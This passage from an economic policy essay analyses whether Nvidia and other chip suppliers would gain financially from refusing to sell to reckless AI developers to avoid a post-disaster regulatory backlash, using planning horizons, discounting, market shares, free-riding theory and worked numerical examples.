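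Oil spills are the clearest example. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for about 14 years before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Environmental groups and sympathetic lawmakers already had proposals, and the spill gave them enough support to pass a law within 17 months. Hurricanes often do more damage, but few groups campaign for better hurricane policy between storms, so Congress mostly pays for relief and rebuilding.

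AI safety organizations want limits on training, some developers want independent oversight, and local campaigners want to stop data centers. The campaign against data centers could hurt chipmakers most, because it attracts people worried about electricity bills as well as people who fear AI. A disaster could unite the two groups against data centers, even ones that had nothing to do with it. But the AI industry has far more money for lobbying than most of its opponents.

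The public would probably favor new rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80 percent of respondents wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. A poll by the news site Heatmap the same year found that only 44 percent of Americans would welcome a data center nearby. Both polls predate the incidents of 2026. Neither measures how much people care about these issues, and politicians can ignore a preference that doesn't affect anyone's vote. A disaster might change how much people care more than it changes what they want.

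### How large the disaster would have to be

A small disaster may have little effect on chip sales. If an AI agent disrupted a hospital network for a few days, officials would probably order an investigation and perhaps require more testing. A disaster that killed thousands of people could lead to rules that chipmakers have reason to fear, such as a moratorium on data centers or a cap on computing power.

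Once a disaster is large enough, making it larger doesn't give chipmakers more reason to favor safer buyers for fear of lost sales, because a company can't lose more than its entire business. If governments would ban most AI after a disaster that killed ten thousand people, a disaster that killed ten million could reduce chip sales hardly any further, although it would kill a thousand times as many people. If a disaster ended normal commerce, chipmakers would have no sales left to lose to regulation.

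The risk reduction in the inequality, $p_0 - p_1$, should therefore include only disasters that are large enough to bring strict rules but small enough to leave a chip market behind. Suppose screening lowered the chance of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points and the chance of civilization collapsing by 1 percentage point. The second reduction would be far more valuable to the world, but a supplier that screened buyers only to avoid regulation would count only the 0.1-point reduction.

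## How far ahead do chipmakers plan?

Nvidia plans its products and purchases in detail about two or three years ahead, and its executives' bonuses depend on results over three years at most. The prospect of losing sales in the mid-2030s therefore probably has little influence on most of its decisions. But Nvidia has also made promises that last 20 years, and most of the value of its shares depends on profits more than three years away. The backlash argument is stronger if the people who decide who gets chips care about these longer horizons.

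| Horizon | How far it reaches at Nvidia |
|---|---|
| Product cycle | A new generation every year, with public plans through 2028 |
| Supply commitments | Mostly to January 2029, according to the schedule from July 2026 |
| Lease guarantees | Up to 20 years, starting around 2028 |
| Executive pay | Results over one year and three years |
| Leadership | 33 years under Jensen Huang, now an interim chief executive |
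| Share price | About 21 times annual earnings in mid-2026 |

### Products and purchases

Nvidia began shipping its newest AI system, Vera Rubin, in large numbers in the quarter that ended in October 2026. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) lists two successors, Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Engineers start work on a chip years before it ships, but Nvidia's public plan ends with Feynman. Its sales forecasts cover a shorter period. Before the November results, a central question for investors was whether Nvidia would keep its growth forecast for the year ending in January 2028, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026).

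Nvidia's suppliers need more notice. The Taiwanese company Kinsus makes substrates, which connect chips to circuit boards. In November it agreed to expand its production for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level. Nvidia expects production to begin in the second half of 2027 and the extra capacity to be ready in the third quarter of 2028.

Suppliers are more willing to expand if Nvidia promises to buy. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to July 2026, and then to $390 billion by November. At the rate Nvidia was then spending to make its products, $390 billion would cover more than three years. Adding commitments to customers brings the total to $540 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

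Most of Nvidia's supply commitments are fairly short. In July they totaled $279 billion, of which Nvidia expected to pay $267 billion by January 2029. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said in November that its supply agreements extend through the end of the decade, so some of the newer ones may last longer.

Nvidia has made longer commitments to help its customers expand. Under its "AI cloud agreements", a cloud company buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia agrees to rent computing power from that company. The cloud company may rent that capacity to someone else instead, which reduces what Nvidia owes. Nvidia's commitments under these agreements totaled $36 billion in July, with $9 billion due after January 2031.

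Nvidia's guarantees of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's data centers in Ohio last longest. They cover part of OpenAI's rent and power bills. The leases run for 20 years, and the amount Nvidia could owe shrinks as OpenAI pays. The developer is building the site in nine phases, and each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for that phase begins. Nvidia expects the first phase to be ready between February 2028 and January 2029, so a disaster in 2027 would come before any of these guarantees had taken effect, unless construction finished early.

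### How commitments change the incentive

Commitments to buy parts make a sudden loss of sales more expensive. Nvidia spends about $25 to make products that it sells for $100. If it loses a sale and can cancel its order for the parts, it loses $75 in profit. If it has to pay for the parts and can't use them elsewhere, it loses the full $100, a third more.

Nvidia's $4.5 billion loss on the H20 was a small example of this problem, and a broad AI backlash could do far more damage. Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of its supply agreements, but it may have to pay extra to do so.

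Nvidia's customers have made shorter commitments than Nvidia has made to its suppliers. In July, contracts lasting more than a year accounted for only $3.2 billion of Nvidia's future revenue. That figure excludes shorter orders, which are probably worth much more. Customers could therefore stop buying long before Nvidia's obligations to its suppliers ended. Customers also owed Nvidia $63 billion for products it had already delivered, and five of them owed 70 percent of that.

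The same commitments make refusing a buyer more expensive. If no one else wants the chips, a refused sale also costs Nvidia $100 instead of $75. The demand loss $L$ and the screening cost $C$ would then both rise by a third, so the inequality from the start would give the same answer.

Timing weakens the incentive these commitments give Nvidia to screen customers. If Nvidia refuses a customer, it loses the sale immediately and still has to pay for the parts. A backlash would reduce sales only after a disaster and new rules, when many of the present commitments would have ended. This hardly matters during a chip shortage, because another customer will take the chips. If supply caught up with demand, Nvidia would have a strong reason to keep every customer, including reckless ones.

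The guarantees create a similar conflict over OpenAI. If OpenAI caused a disaster and went bankrupt, Nvidia might have to pay OpenAI's rent for years, so it has a long-term interest in OpenAI's safety and good reason to ask the company to be careful. But Nvidia would find it hard to threaten to stop selling OpenAI chips, because doing so could also bankrupt OpenAI.

More investors may soon have a similar interest. Nvidia (2026) announced plans with BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and four other financial companies to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Investors whose money is tied up in data centers for years will care what happens after the next product cycle. They will also want paying customers to fill those data centers.

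### TSMC and ASML

TSMC has to plan further ahead than Nvidia because it owns the factories. It started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. It writes off most of its machines over five years, but a factory can earn money for much longer. In January 2026 TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, and its chief executive, C. C. Wei, admitted he was nervous about whether demand for AI would justify the expense.

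ASML plans even further ahead. It spent more than €6 billion over 17 years to develop extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. In 2024 it gave investors a sales target for 2030.

Nvidia, by contrast, owned only $14.3 billion of property and equipment in July, less than it earns in a month. If AI rules caused a ten-year slump in chip sales, Nvidia could cut its orders once its existing commitments ended, but TSMC would still have half-empty factories. TSMC could use some of them to make chips for phones and cars, and ASML's machines are useful for making any advanced chip, so neither company depends entirely on AI.

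The suppliers that plan furthest ahead are therefore also the most distant from the AI developers. Nvidia's purchase commitments bring its planning horizon somewhat closer to theirs, because they make Nvidia bear part of the risk that new factories will stand idle. But the commitments usually last only a few years, much less time than the factories.

### What executives are paid for

Nvidia's 2025 proxy statement, the annual document that explains executive pay, describes three main incentives:

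- Cash bonuses depended on one year's revenue.
- Some share awards depended on one year's operating profit, and executives received the shares in stages over four years.
- Other share awards depended on how Nvidia's shares performed against the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over three years.

An executive who refuses a large order in a weak market could lose part of that year's bonus, and the pay plan will not reward the refusal if it prevents a backlash in 2035.

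A backlash within the next few years would be different, because executives and other employees own shares and expect to receive more. In July, Nvidia employees held awards for 168 million shares that they had not yet fully earned, worth about $35 billion at the average price Nvidia paid for its own shares that quarter. Nvidia expects to record the remaining cost of these awards over an average of 2.6 years. An AI disaster that frightened investors in 2028 would hurt many of these people immediately, even if Congress took years to pass a law.

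### Do companies neglect the distant future?

The best-known evidence that companies sacrifice long-term value for short-term earnings is *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), a survey of 401 financial executives. To meet an earnings target, 80 percent said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance, and more than half would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value. Seventy-eight percent would give up some long-term value to make earnings smoother.

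These answers describe what executives thought they would do, and many of the sacrifices may have been small. But studies of actual investment are consistent with them. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared American companies listed on the stock market with similar private ones, and found that the listed companies invested less and responded less to new opportunities. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) found that companies slowed their investment growth when their chief executives were about to gain the right to sell a lot of shares.

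Critics doubt that this seriously harms the economy. The economist Steven Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, points out that people have complained about short-termism for decades. If they were right, American companies should have become less profitable by now, but their profits remained high. The legal scholar Mark Roe similarly argues that investors have valued technology companies very highly even when they had little current profit, and that research spending has grown.

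Nvidia's history supports the critics, because the company has not sacrificed every long-term project to meet quarterly targets. In 2006 it introduced CUDA, software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations. CUDA cost a great deal and brought in little for years, until AI researchers began to rely on it in the 2010s. Nvidia also spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, 64 percent more than a year earlier.

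But an investment like CUDA is easier to defend than an effort to prevent a disaster. While executives waited for profits from CUDA, they could count the programmers who used it. If Nvidia turns away a reckless buyer and no disaster follows, no one can tell whether the refusal made any difference, but the lost sale appears in the next quarter's accounts. Even a patient company might therefore do too little to prevent disasters.

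### The change of leadership

Huang, who cofounded Nvidia and led it for 33 years, resigned on November 12, 2026. The board has said that he left after disclosures about personal behavior that violated its code of conduct, and that it does not plan to bring him back. Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer since 2013, kept that job and became interim chief executive while the board looks for a permanent one.

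A founder can have a longer horizon than a hired manager. Huang owned between 3 and 4 percent of Nvidia in 2025, so a lasting fall in its value would have cost him far more than a lost bonus. He had also run the company long enough to see CUDA succeed. The median tenure of S&P 500 chief executives was 4.8 years in 2022, according to the research firm Equilar. If Huang's successor starts in 2027 and stays for that long, he or she would leave before a backlash that began in 2033.

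Still, Nvidia's planning horizon may not shrink. Its purchase agreements, lease guarantees and product plans remain in place, and the board could tie the next chief executive's pay to results over more than three years. Kress told investors that Nvidia's ambition would not change. Kerravala was convinced that the company could operate without Huang but thought it had yet to show who would decide its long-term direction.

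For now, a policy whose benefits are years away may have to wait. An interim chief executive usually leaves major changes to a successor, and screening buyers for safety would be one. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties responded to the scandal by calling for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Whoever runs Nvidia will probably have to deal with those demands before considering rules that might follow a future disaster.

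### What a future loss is worth today

As in the formula for the demand loss, a later loss counts for less, because money a company has now can earn a return. At a discount rate of $r$, a single loss of $X$ in $t$ years is worth this much today:

$$PV = \frac{X}{(1+r)^t}$$

The table applies the formula to a loss of $100 billion.

| When the loss comes | At 5% a year | At 10% a year | At 15% a year |
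|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | $86 billion | $75 billion | $66 billion |
| In 10 years | $61 billion | $39 billion | $25 billion |
| In 20 years | $38 billion | $15 billion | $6 billion |

A company that requires a return of 10 percent a year should be willing to spend up to $39 billion today to avoid a certain loss of $100 billion in ten years. Some companies require a higher return. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (Poterba and Summers, 1995) found that large American companies required an average return of 12.2 percent above inflation on new projects. With inflation of 2 or 3 percent, that is close to the rate in the last column.

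Discounting makes a distant backlash count for less, but a short planning horizon has a much larger effect, because a company that looks only three years ahead ignores everything after that. Suppose new AI rules would cost Nvidia $100 billion in profit every year for ten years, starting three years from now. That yearly loss would be less than half of Nvidia's annual profit at the October 2026 rate. At a 10 percent discount rate, the total loss is still worth about $508 billion today. A manager who looks only three years ahead would count just the first $75 billion, or 15 percent of the total.

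### The years of profit in the share price

Shareholders have a reason to look further ahead, because Nvidia's shares sold for about 21 times a year's earnings in the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia bought back 94 million shares that quarter for $19.7 billion, about $209 each, and earned $2.46 per share, or $9.84 at an annual rate.

At a 10 percent discount rate, a company that earned the same profit every year forever would be worth ten times its annual earnings. Investors who paid 21 times earnings for Nvidia must have expected its profits to grow, or used a lower discount rate. Even if profits stayed level, at the 10 percent rate 75 percent of the company's value would come from profits more than three years away and 39 percent from profits more than ten years away, and growth would raise both percentages.

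A disaster could therefore reduce Nvidia's market value long before it reduced the company's sales. If investors came to think strict rules were likely in 2030, they would sell their shares right away. Large shareholders, including Nvidia's executives, would then lose money years before the rules took effect.

But making a disaster less likely would do little to raise the share price. Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion at $209 a share. Suppose a disaster would cut that in half and screening buyers lowered the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit would be $2.5 billion, or only 0.05 percent of Nvidia's value. The shares often move by more than 1 percent in a day, so no one would notice the difference. Investors would also have to believe that the screening worked, which they could not easily check.

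Shareholders who own stock across the whole market might care more, since a disaster would also hurt their other investments. A pension fund with shares in Nvidia, banks and airlines could sensibly want Nvidia to give up some profit to prevent a disaster. That would be a reason to favor safer buyers, but a separate one from Nvidia's fear of losing its own sales.

### Would faster AI progress bring the loss closer?

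If AI becomes capable of causing a major disaster within the next few years, the backlash could come within the period Nvidia normally plans for. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. Other forecasts are much slower. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, although many forecasters have since moved their dates earlier.

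A disaster might not happen when very capable AI arrives, and it would not reduce chip sales immediately. If a disaster happened in late 2028 and Congress acted as quickly as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a new law would pass in 2030, a little more than three years from now. Data centers already under construction might keep chip sales up for another year or two. If the response instead took more than five years, as it did with dangerous virus research after COVID, the rules would come in 2034.

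At a discount rate of 10 percent, a loss in 2030 would count as roughly 70 percent of its full amount today, and a loss in 2034 as about half. Both are large enough to matter to a company that discounts normally. But Nvidia judges its executives over three years, and even 2030 is just beyond that period. For them, the fall in the share price right after the disaster would matter more than the eventual loss of sales.

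Faster AI progress could also make later losses count for less. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people who expect AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, have less reason to save, which should raise long-term interest rates. If Nvidia's discount rate rose to 20 percent, a $100 billion loss in ten years would be worth only $16 billion today. A backlash in 2029 would still alarm the company, but the decades of lost business that make the nuclear comparison so striking would add little to the present value of its losses.

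Investors do not seem to expect anything so dramatic. In June 2026 Nvidia borrowed $3.5 billion until 2056 at 5.625 percent a year, only about 1.4 percentage points more than it paid to borrow until 2028. This is weak evidence, since investors could be wrong about AI or plan to sell before 2056.

Short timelines also give chipmakers more to lose by being cautious. If AI developers think the next three years will decide which of them dominates the industry, they will pay more for chips now and resent any delay. Nvidia would have less time to work out which buyers are safe, and would have to do so while its profits were growing unusually fast.

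A forecast can change Nvidia's behavior only if the company's managers believe it. By July 2026, Nvidia had agreed to buy supply that was mostly due before February 2029, the period when the faster forecasts would make a disaster more likely. Its managers may have decided that the potential profit was worth the risk, or that they could cancel enough orders in an emergency. But they probably would not have more than doubled those commitments in three months if they had thought strict limits on AI were likely before 2029.

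## Would one supplier gain enough from refusing a risky buyer?

Nvidia is so large that free riding by other chipmakers wouldn't by itself stop it from refusing a risky buyer. But refusing would rarely be profitable unless other customers were waiting for the same chips. Under illustrative assumptions, turning away a customer that provides 5 percent of its revenue would cost Nvidia about 22 times what it could expect to gain from a lower chance of backlash. During a shortage, refusing would cost almost nothing, although the buyer may then rent the same chips from a cloud company.

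### Why the supplier that refuses pays alone

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when companies will all benefit from something whether or not they help pay for it, each has a reason to let the others pay. Avoiding a disaster is such a benefit, because every chip supplier would escape the backlash but only the one that refused the sale would lose the revenue. If Nvidia refused, AMD could do even better than an ordinary free rider, because it might win the customer.

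Olson saw an exception for groups with one very large member. Let $V$ be what all suppliers together could expect to gain from a refusal, $s$ one supplier's share of that gain, and $C$ the cost of refusing. The supplier benefits from acting alone if

$$s \times V > C$$

This is the same inequality as for buyer screening, with the supplier's gain written as a share of the industry's. If a refusal is worth $3 billion to all suppliers together and costs $1 billion, a supplier with two-thirds of the gain gets $2 billion and should refuse the sale even if nobody helps. A supplier with 5 percent of the gain should make the sale, because the $150 million it would get from refusing is less than the cost.

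Large members of a group often pay more than their share. In 1966 Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found that the larger members of NATO spent a larger part of their national income on defense than the smaller ones, which could count on American protection anyway. But a large member still does too little, because it ignores what the others gain. In the example, the supplier with two-thirds of the gain would not refuse the buyer if refusing cost it $2.5 billion, even though the industry as a whole would come out half a billion dollars ahead.

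### How much of the market Nvidia has

Nvidia's share is large enough that Olson's exception might apply. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares the computing power that five chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, or the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many operations per second.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share | Main users |
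|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | Cloud companies and AI developers |
| Google (TPU) | 976,000 | 22% | Google and some of its cloud customers |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | Cloud companies and AI developers |
| Amazon (Trainium) | 221,000 | 5% | Amazon and its cloud customers |
| Huawei (Ascend) | 132,000 | 3% | Chinese companies |

Such figures are rough. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of similar estimates, the high end of a typical range is about twice the low end, and the numbers for Amazon are the least certain.

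Estimates of Nvidia's share in 2026 also depend on what they count. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts it at about three-fifths of AI computing power. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts it at about 70 percent of the market, and Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) gives 90 percent. The highest figure presumably leaves out most of the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. Nvidia has little competition among companies that mainly sell chips to others. According to Huxiu, AMD's data-center revenue was $6.7 billion in a recent quarter, while Nvidia's was $89 billion.

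A backlash would take away profit, and Nvidia probably has an even larger share of the profit than of the chips. Huxiu reports that Nvidia's margin is about 20 percentage points higher than its closest competitor's.

But Nvidia's lead may be shrinking. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about twice what Google shipped at the end of 2025. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that AMD and other smaller rivals had also begun to win over Nvidia's customers before Huang resigned. With a smaller market share, Nvidia would gain less from preventing a disaster, and more capable rivals would make it easier for refused customers to buy elsewhere.

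Huawei is a serious alternative mainly in China, where domestic chips had more than half of the market by July 2026 (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million (2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so they estimate that Huawei's total output will provide about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia's.

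Free riding is much less of a problem for TSMC and ASML. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Each would suffer almost all the loss at its own stage of production, and a customer it refused would have no comparable supplier. But ASML can't keep a machine from one reckless AI developer without keeping it from a whole factory. TSMC could ask chip designers where their chips will end up, but it probably knows even less than Nvidia about what developers do with them.

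Google has a different problem, because it competes with the developers that use its TPUs. If it refused to supply Anthropic on safety grounds, many people would suspect it of trying to hold back a rival.

### What large buyers can do in return

Nvidia depends on a few customers. In the first half of fiscal 2027, which ended in July 2026, three direct customers provided 44 percent of its revenue (16, 15 and 13 percent). The mix changes quickly, since in the second quarter alone Nvidia listed only one large direct customer, at 16 percent.

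Nvidia uses the term "direct customer" for any company that buys from it directly, including distributors and server assemblers, so these customers are not necessarily AI developers. A chip may pass through an assembler and then a cloud company before a developer uses it, so refusing the largest direct customer could cut off many careful developers along with a reckless one.

The companies at the end of that chain are also very large. Hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and internet companies, accounted for $48.7 billion of Nvidia's $89.0 billion in data-center revenue in the July quarter. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

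A hyperscaler that resented Nvidia's conditions could shift more of its spending to its own chips. According to Tom's Hardware, every major hyperscaler now designs its own chips, and servers with custom chips are expected to make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. AI developers are also looking for alternatives to Nvidia. OpenAI is working on a chip with Broadcom, and Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for other companies' chips.

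Most of these buyers still need Nvidia, because no one else makes enough chips to replace it. But Nvidia already takes large risks to keep them. It is guaranteeing up to $105 billion of OpenAI's rent and power bills in Ohio, and in return the site will host almost nothing but Nvidia's AI equipment. Nvidia would need a strong reason to refuse to sell to OpenAI after taking on that much risk to keep it from using other chips.

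### A worked example

The revenue, profit and margin below come from Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended in October 2026. The other numbers are illustrative.

Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion that quarter. Over a full year at the same rate, it would earn about $261 billion on revenue of $463 billion. If rules adopted after an AI disaster reduced its profit by 30 percent for five years, it would lose

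$$0.30 \times 5 \times \$261\text{ billion} \approx \$392\text{ billion}$$

That is the loss before discounting, which would make it smaller.

If refusing one risky buyer lowers the yearly chance of such a disaster by 0.2 percentage points, the expected gain is 0.2 percent of $392 billion, or about $0.8 billion a year.

If the buyer provides 5 percent of Nvidia's revenue, it spends about $23 billion a year with Nvidia. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is about 75 percent. If nobody else wants the chips, refusing the buyer therefore costs Nvidia about $17 billion a year, or the full $23 billion if Nvidia can't cancel its orders for parts.

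Nvidia would break even only if the refusal lowered the yearly chance of a disaster by about 4.4 percentage points, a very large reduction to expect from refusing one customer. Even if all AI developers together created a 4 percent chance of disaster each year, and refusing this buyer removed all of it, Nvidia would still lose money.

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The expected gain always supposes a reduction of 0.2 percentage points.

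| Case | Expected gain per year | Cost per year | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $0.8 billion | $17 billion | 4.4 points |
| Nvidia loses all its profit for ten years | $5.2 billion | $17 billion | 0.7 points |
| Buyer provides 1% of revenue | $0.8 billion | $3.5 billion | 0.9 points |
| Buyer provides 16% of revenue | $0.8 billion | $55 billion | 14 points |
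| Other customers take half of the chips | $0.8 billion | $8.7 billion | 2.2 points |
| Other customers take 99% of the chips | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion | 0.04 points |
| Supplier a tenth the size, same order | $0.08 billion | $17 billion | 44 points |
| Supplier a tenth the size, order a tenth the size | $0.08 billion | $1.7 billion | 4.4 points |

Even if regulation after a disaster would cost the supplier all its profit for ten years, refusing the buyer would not be worth it financially if the chips went unsold. Refusing a small customer costs much less, but a small customer is also less likely to have enough computing power to cause a disaster.

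Nvidia's growth doesn't change the break-even point. The revenue cancels out and leaves a formula made of ratios:

$$p_0 - p_1 = \frac{b \times m}{f \times n \times k}$$

Here $b$ is the buyer's share of revenue, $m$ is the gross margin, $f$ is the fraction of profit lost in a backlash, $n$ is the number of years the loss lasts, and $k$ is profit as a share of revenue, about 56 percent for Nvidia. Martin (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026*, reports that Nvidia expects up to $428 billion in sales this fiscal year. If sales grew as fast as Nvidia forecasts and the ratios stayed the same, Nvidia would have more to lose from a backlash but would also give up more by refusing a customer with a 5 percent share of revenue.

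The example somewhat overstates the cost of refusing, because it compares profit after tax with a margin before tax. At Nvidia's tax rate of 16.5 percent, refusing would cost about $14.5 billion, and the break-even point would fall from 4.4 to 3.7 points. In July, Nvidia also held stakes in other companies worth about $94 billion, and a backlash against AI could reduce their value. If Nvidia lost half of that value as well, the break-even point would be 3.9 points without the tax correction.

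Free riding explains little of the gap. If Nvidia suffers two-thirds of all chip designers' losses, the industry's total losses are about $588 billion. A single company that owned the entire industry would still need a reduction of 2.9 points to justify the $17 billion cost, compared with 4.4 points for Nvidia. The main problem is that one customer's purchases are worth a lot and refusing them probably does little.

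Free riding is a much larger obstacle for a small supplier. A company a tenth of Nvidia's size could justify refusing the same $23 billion order, which would be half of its revenue, only if doing so reduced the danger by 44 points. For an order a tenth as large, it would need a reduction of 4.4 points, the same as Nvidia. But withholding a tenth as many chips would presumably reduce the danger by much less, perhaps by 0.02 points instead of 0.2. The supplier would then give up $1.7 billion for an expected gain of about $8 million.

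### What a chip shortage changes

If another customer will pay the same price for the chips, Nvidia loses almost nothing by refusing a risky buyer. With a gain of 0.2 percentage points, refusing is worthwhile as long as other customers buy more than about 95 percent of those chips.

There is good evidence that Nvidia can redirect its production this way. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), when uncertainty over the rules held up sales of its H200 chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved production capacity at TSMC to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and others had already ordered. Demand was strong enough that even the older H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier.

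TSMC already chooses customers on more than price. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for companies with a long record of reliable orders, such as Apple, even if they pay less, and that it turned down Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for more. TSMC does this because it fears demand for AI chips could suddenly disappear. A supplier willing to give up some revenue to protect itself from a collapse in AI demand might do the same to avoid a backlash, though a customer's past orders are much easier to check than its safety.

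When refusing a buyer costs little, a supplier's size also matters more. If Nvidia spent $100 million a year on vetting buyers and could resell every chip it withheld, an expected gain of $0.8 billion would more than cover the expense. A supplier a tenth the size would gain only $78 million from the same reduction in risk, less than the cost of the vetting, so it would be better off leaving the vetting to Nvidia. Olson's exception fits Nvidia best in this situation.

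However, Nvidia gains from refusing a buyer only if the next customer pays nearly as much. A price 3.4 percent lower for the $23 billion worth of chips would erase the whole expected gain. A reckless developer may well outbid other customers by more than that, particularly if it expects to beat its competitors by spending less time on safety.

The line of waiting buyers may also be shorter than it looks. During the chip shortage that followed the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, many customers ordered more than they needed to make sure they got enough. When manufacturers expanded, they found that some of the demand did not exist. If AI companies are also over-ordering now, Nvidia could refuse one buyer and then have others cancel their orders.

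A supplier that refuses a customer during a shortage can also lose sales after the shortage ends. Suppose Nvidia refuses the $23 billion buyer for one year and resells all the chips, but the buyer switches to another supplier for the next five years. If Nvidia can't replace those later sales, it gives up about $87 billion in gross profit for one year of lower risk, and the break-even point rises to 22 percentage points. Other customers might also look for a second supplier if they thought Nvidia could turn them away.

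No one knows when supply will catch up. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that it would take until 2027, while the head of SK Hynix has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030. Epoch AI wrote in November that the leaders of most major AI companies still wanted more chips than they could get. Nvidia can therefore refuse buyers for now without losing much money. But a policy that depends on a shortage may end just as chips become easier for everyone to buy, including reckless developers.

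Even a later place in the queue could hurt a reckless developer, because the computing power the industry adds each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If the developer waited nine months for its chips, its competitors would by then be getting roughly twice as much new computing power each quarter. The developer would have a reason to improve its safety practices if doing so moved it up the queue, and Nvidia could keep the customer.

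### Where a refused buyer could get computing power

So far the example has simply assumed that refusing the buyer reduces the risk by 0.2 percentage points. The real reduction depends on how much of the computing power the buyer can replace and on who gets the chips instead:

$$p_0 - p_1 = (1 - \sigma) \times (r_b - r_n)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the share of the order that the refused buyer replaces elsewhere, $r_b$ is the yearly chance that the buyer's use of the chips causes a disaster, and $r_n$ is the yearly chance if other customers use them. The formula simplifies by treating danger as proportional to computing power.

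If the buyer would add 1 percentage point of risk and other customers would add none, but the buyer can replace 80 percent of the chips, refusing the buyer reduces the risk by 0.2 points. If the other customers are half as dangerous as the refused buyer, the reduction falls to 0.1 points and Nvidia's expected gain falls to about $0.4 billion a year. If all leading developers are equally dangerous, Nvidia gains nothing, however little the refusal costs. In a shortage, someone else will use the chips, so Nvidia has to know which developers are safer, not just that one of them is unsafe.

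Rival chip designers could not quickly fill a large order that Nvidia refused. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the most important type of advanced packaging in 2025, according to Epoch AI. AMD would need more of both to serve the refused customer, and would have to compete with Nvidia for them. CNAS reports that even Google fell short of its production plans for 2026 because it had not reserved enough manufacturing capacity. But capacity does expand, as the doubling of Google's TPU shipments later that year showed.

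A developer that Nvidia refused could more easily rent Nvidia chips from a cloud company that already had them. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to forbid its cloud customers to serve the developer. Small cloud companies that depend on Nvidia might accept such a rule, but hyperscalers that design their own chips could refuse.

Even governments have trouble enforcing limits on where chips end up. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. A well-known American developer couldn't easily hide a data center full of smuggled chips, but a chipmaker's policy wouldn't carry criminal penalties.

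The developer would also keep the chips it already had. Half of the leading chip designs Epoch AI examined were still being used to train frontier models 3.9 years after their release, so a refusal would be more likely to slow the developer than to stop it.

How a developer responds to having fewer chips could matter as much as how many it loses. It might train smaller models, which would probably be safer, or it might keep its training runs the same size and spend less computing power on testing and monitoring. In the second case, refusing to sell could make a disaster more likely. A supplier could avoid this problem by offering faster delivery in return for better safety work, since the developer would get more computing power and have to use some of it for safety.

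### How nuclear operators policed one another

Companies with a shared reputation have sometimes overcome free riding by setting up an organization to watch all of them. The best-known example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees's history of it, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant would threaten them all.

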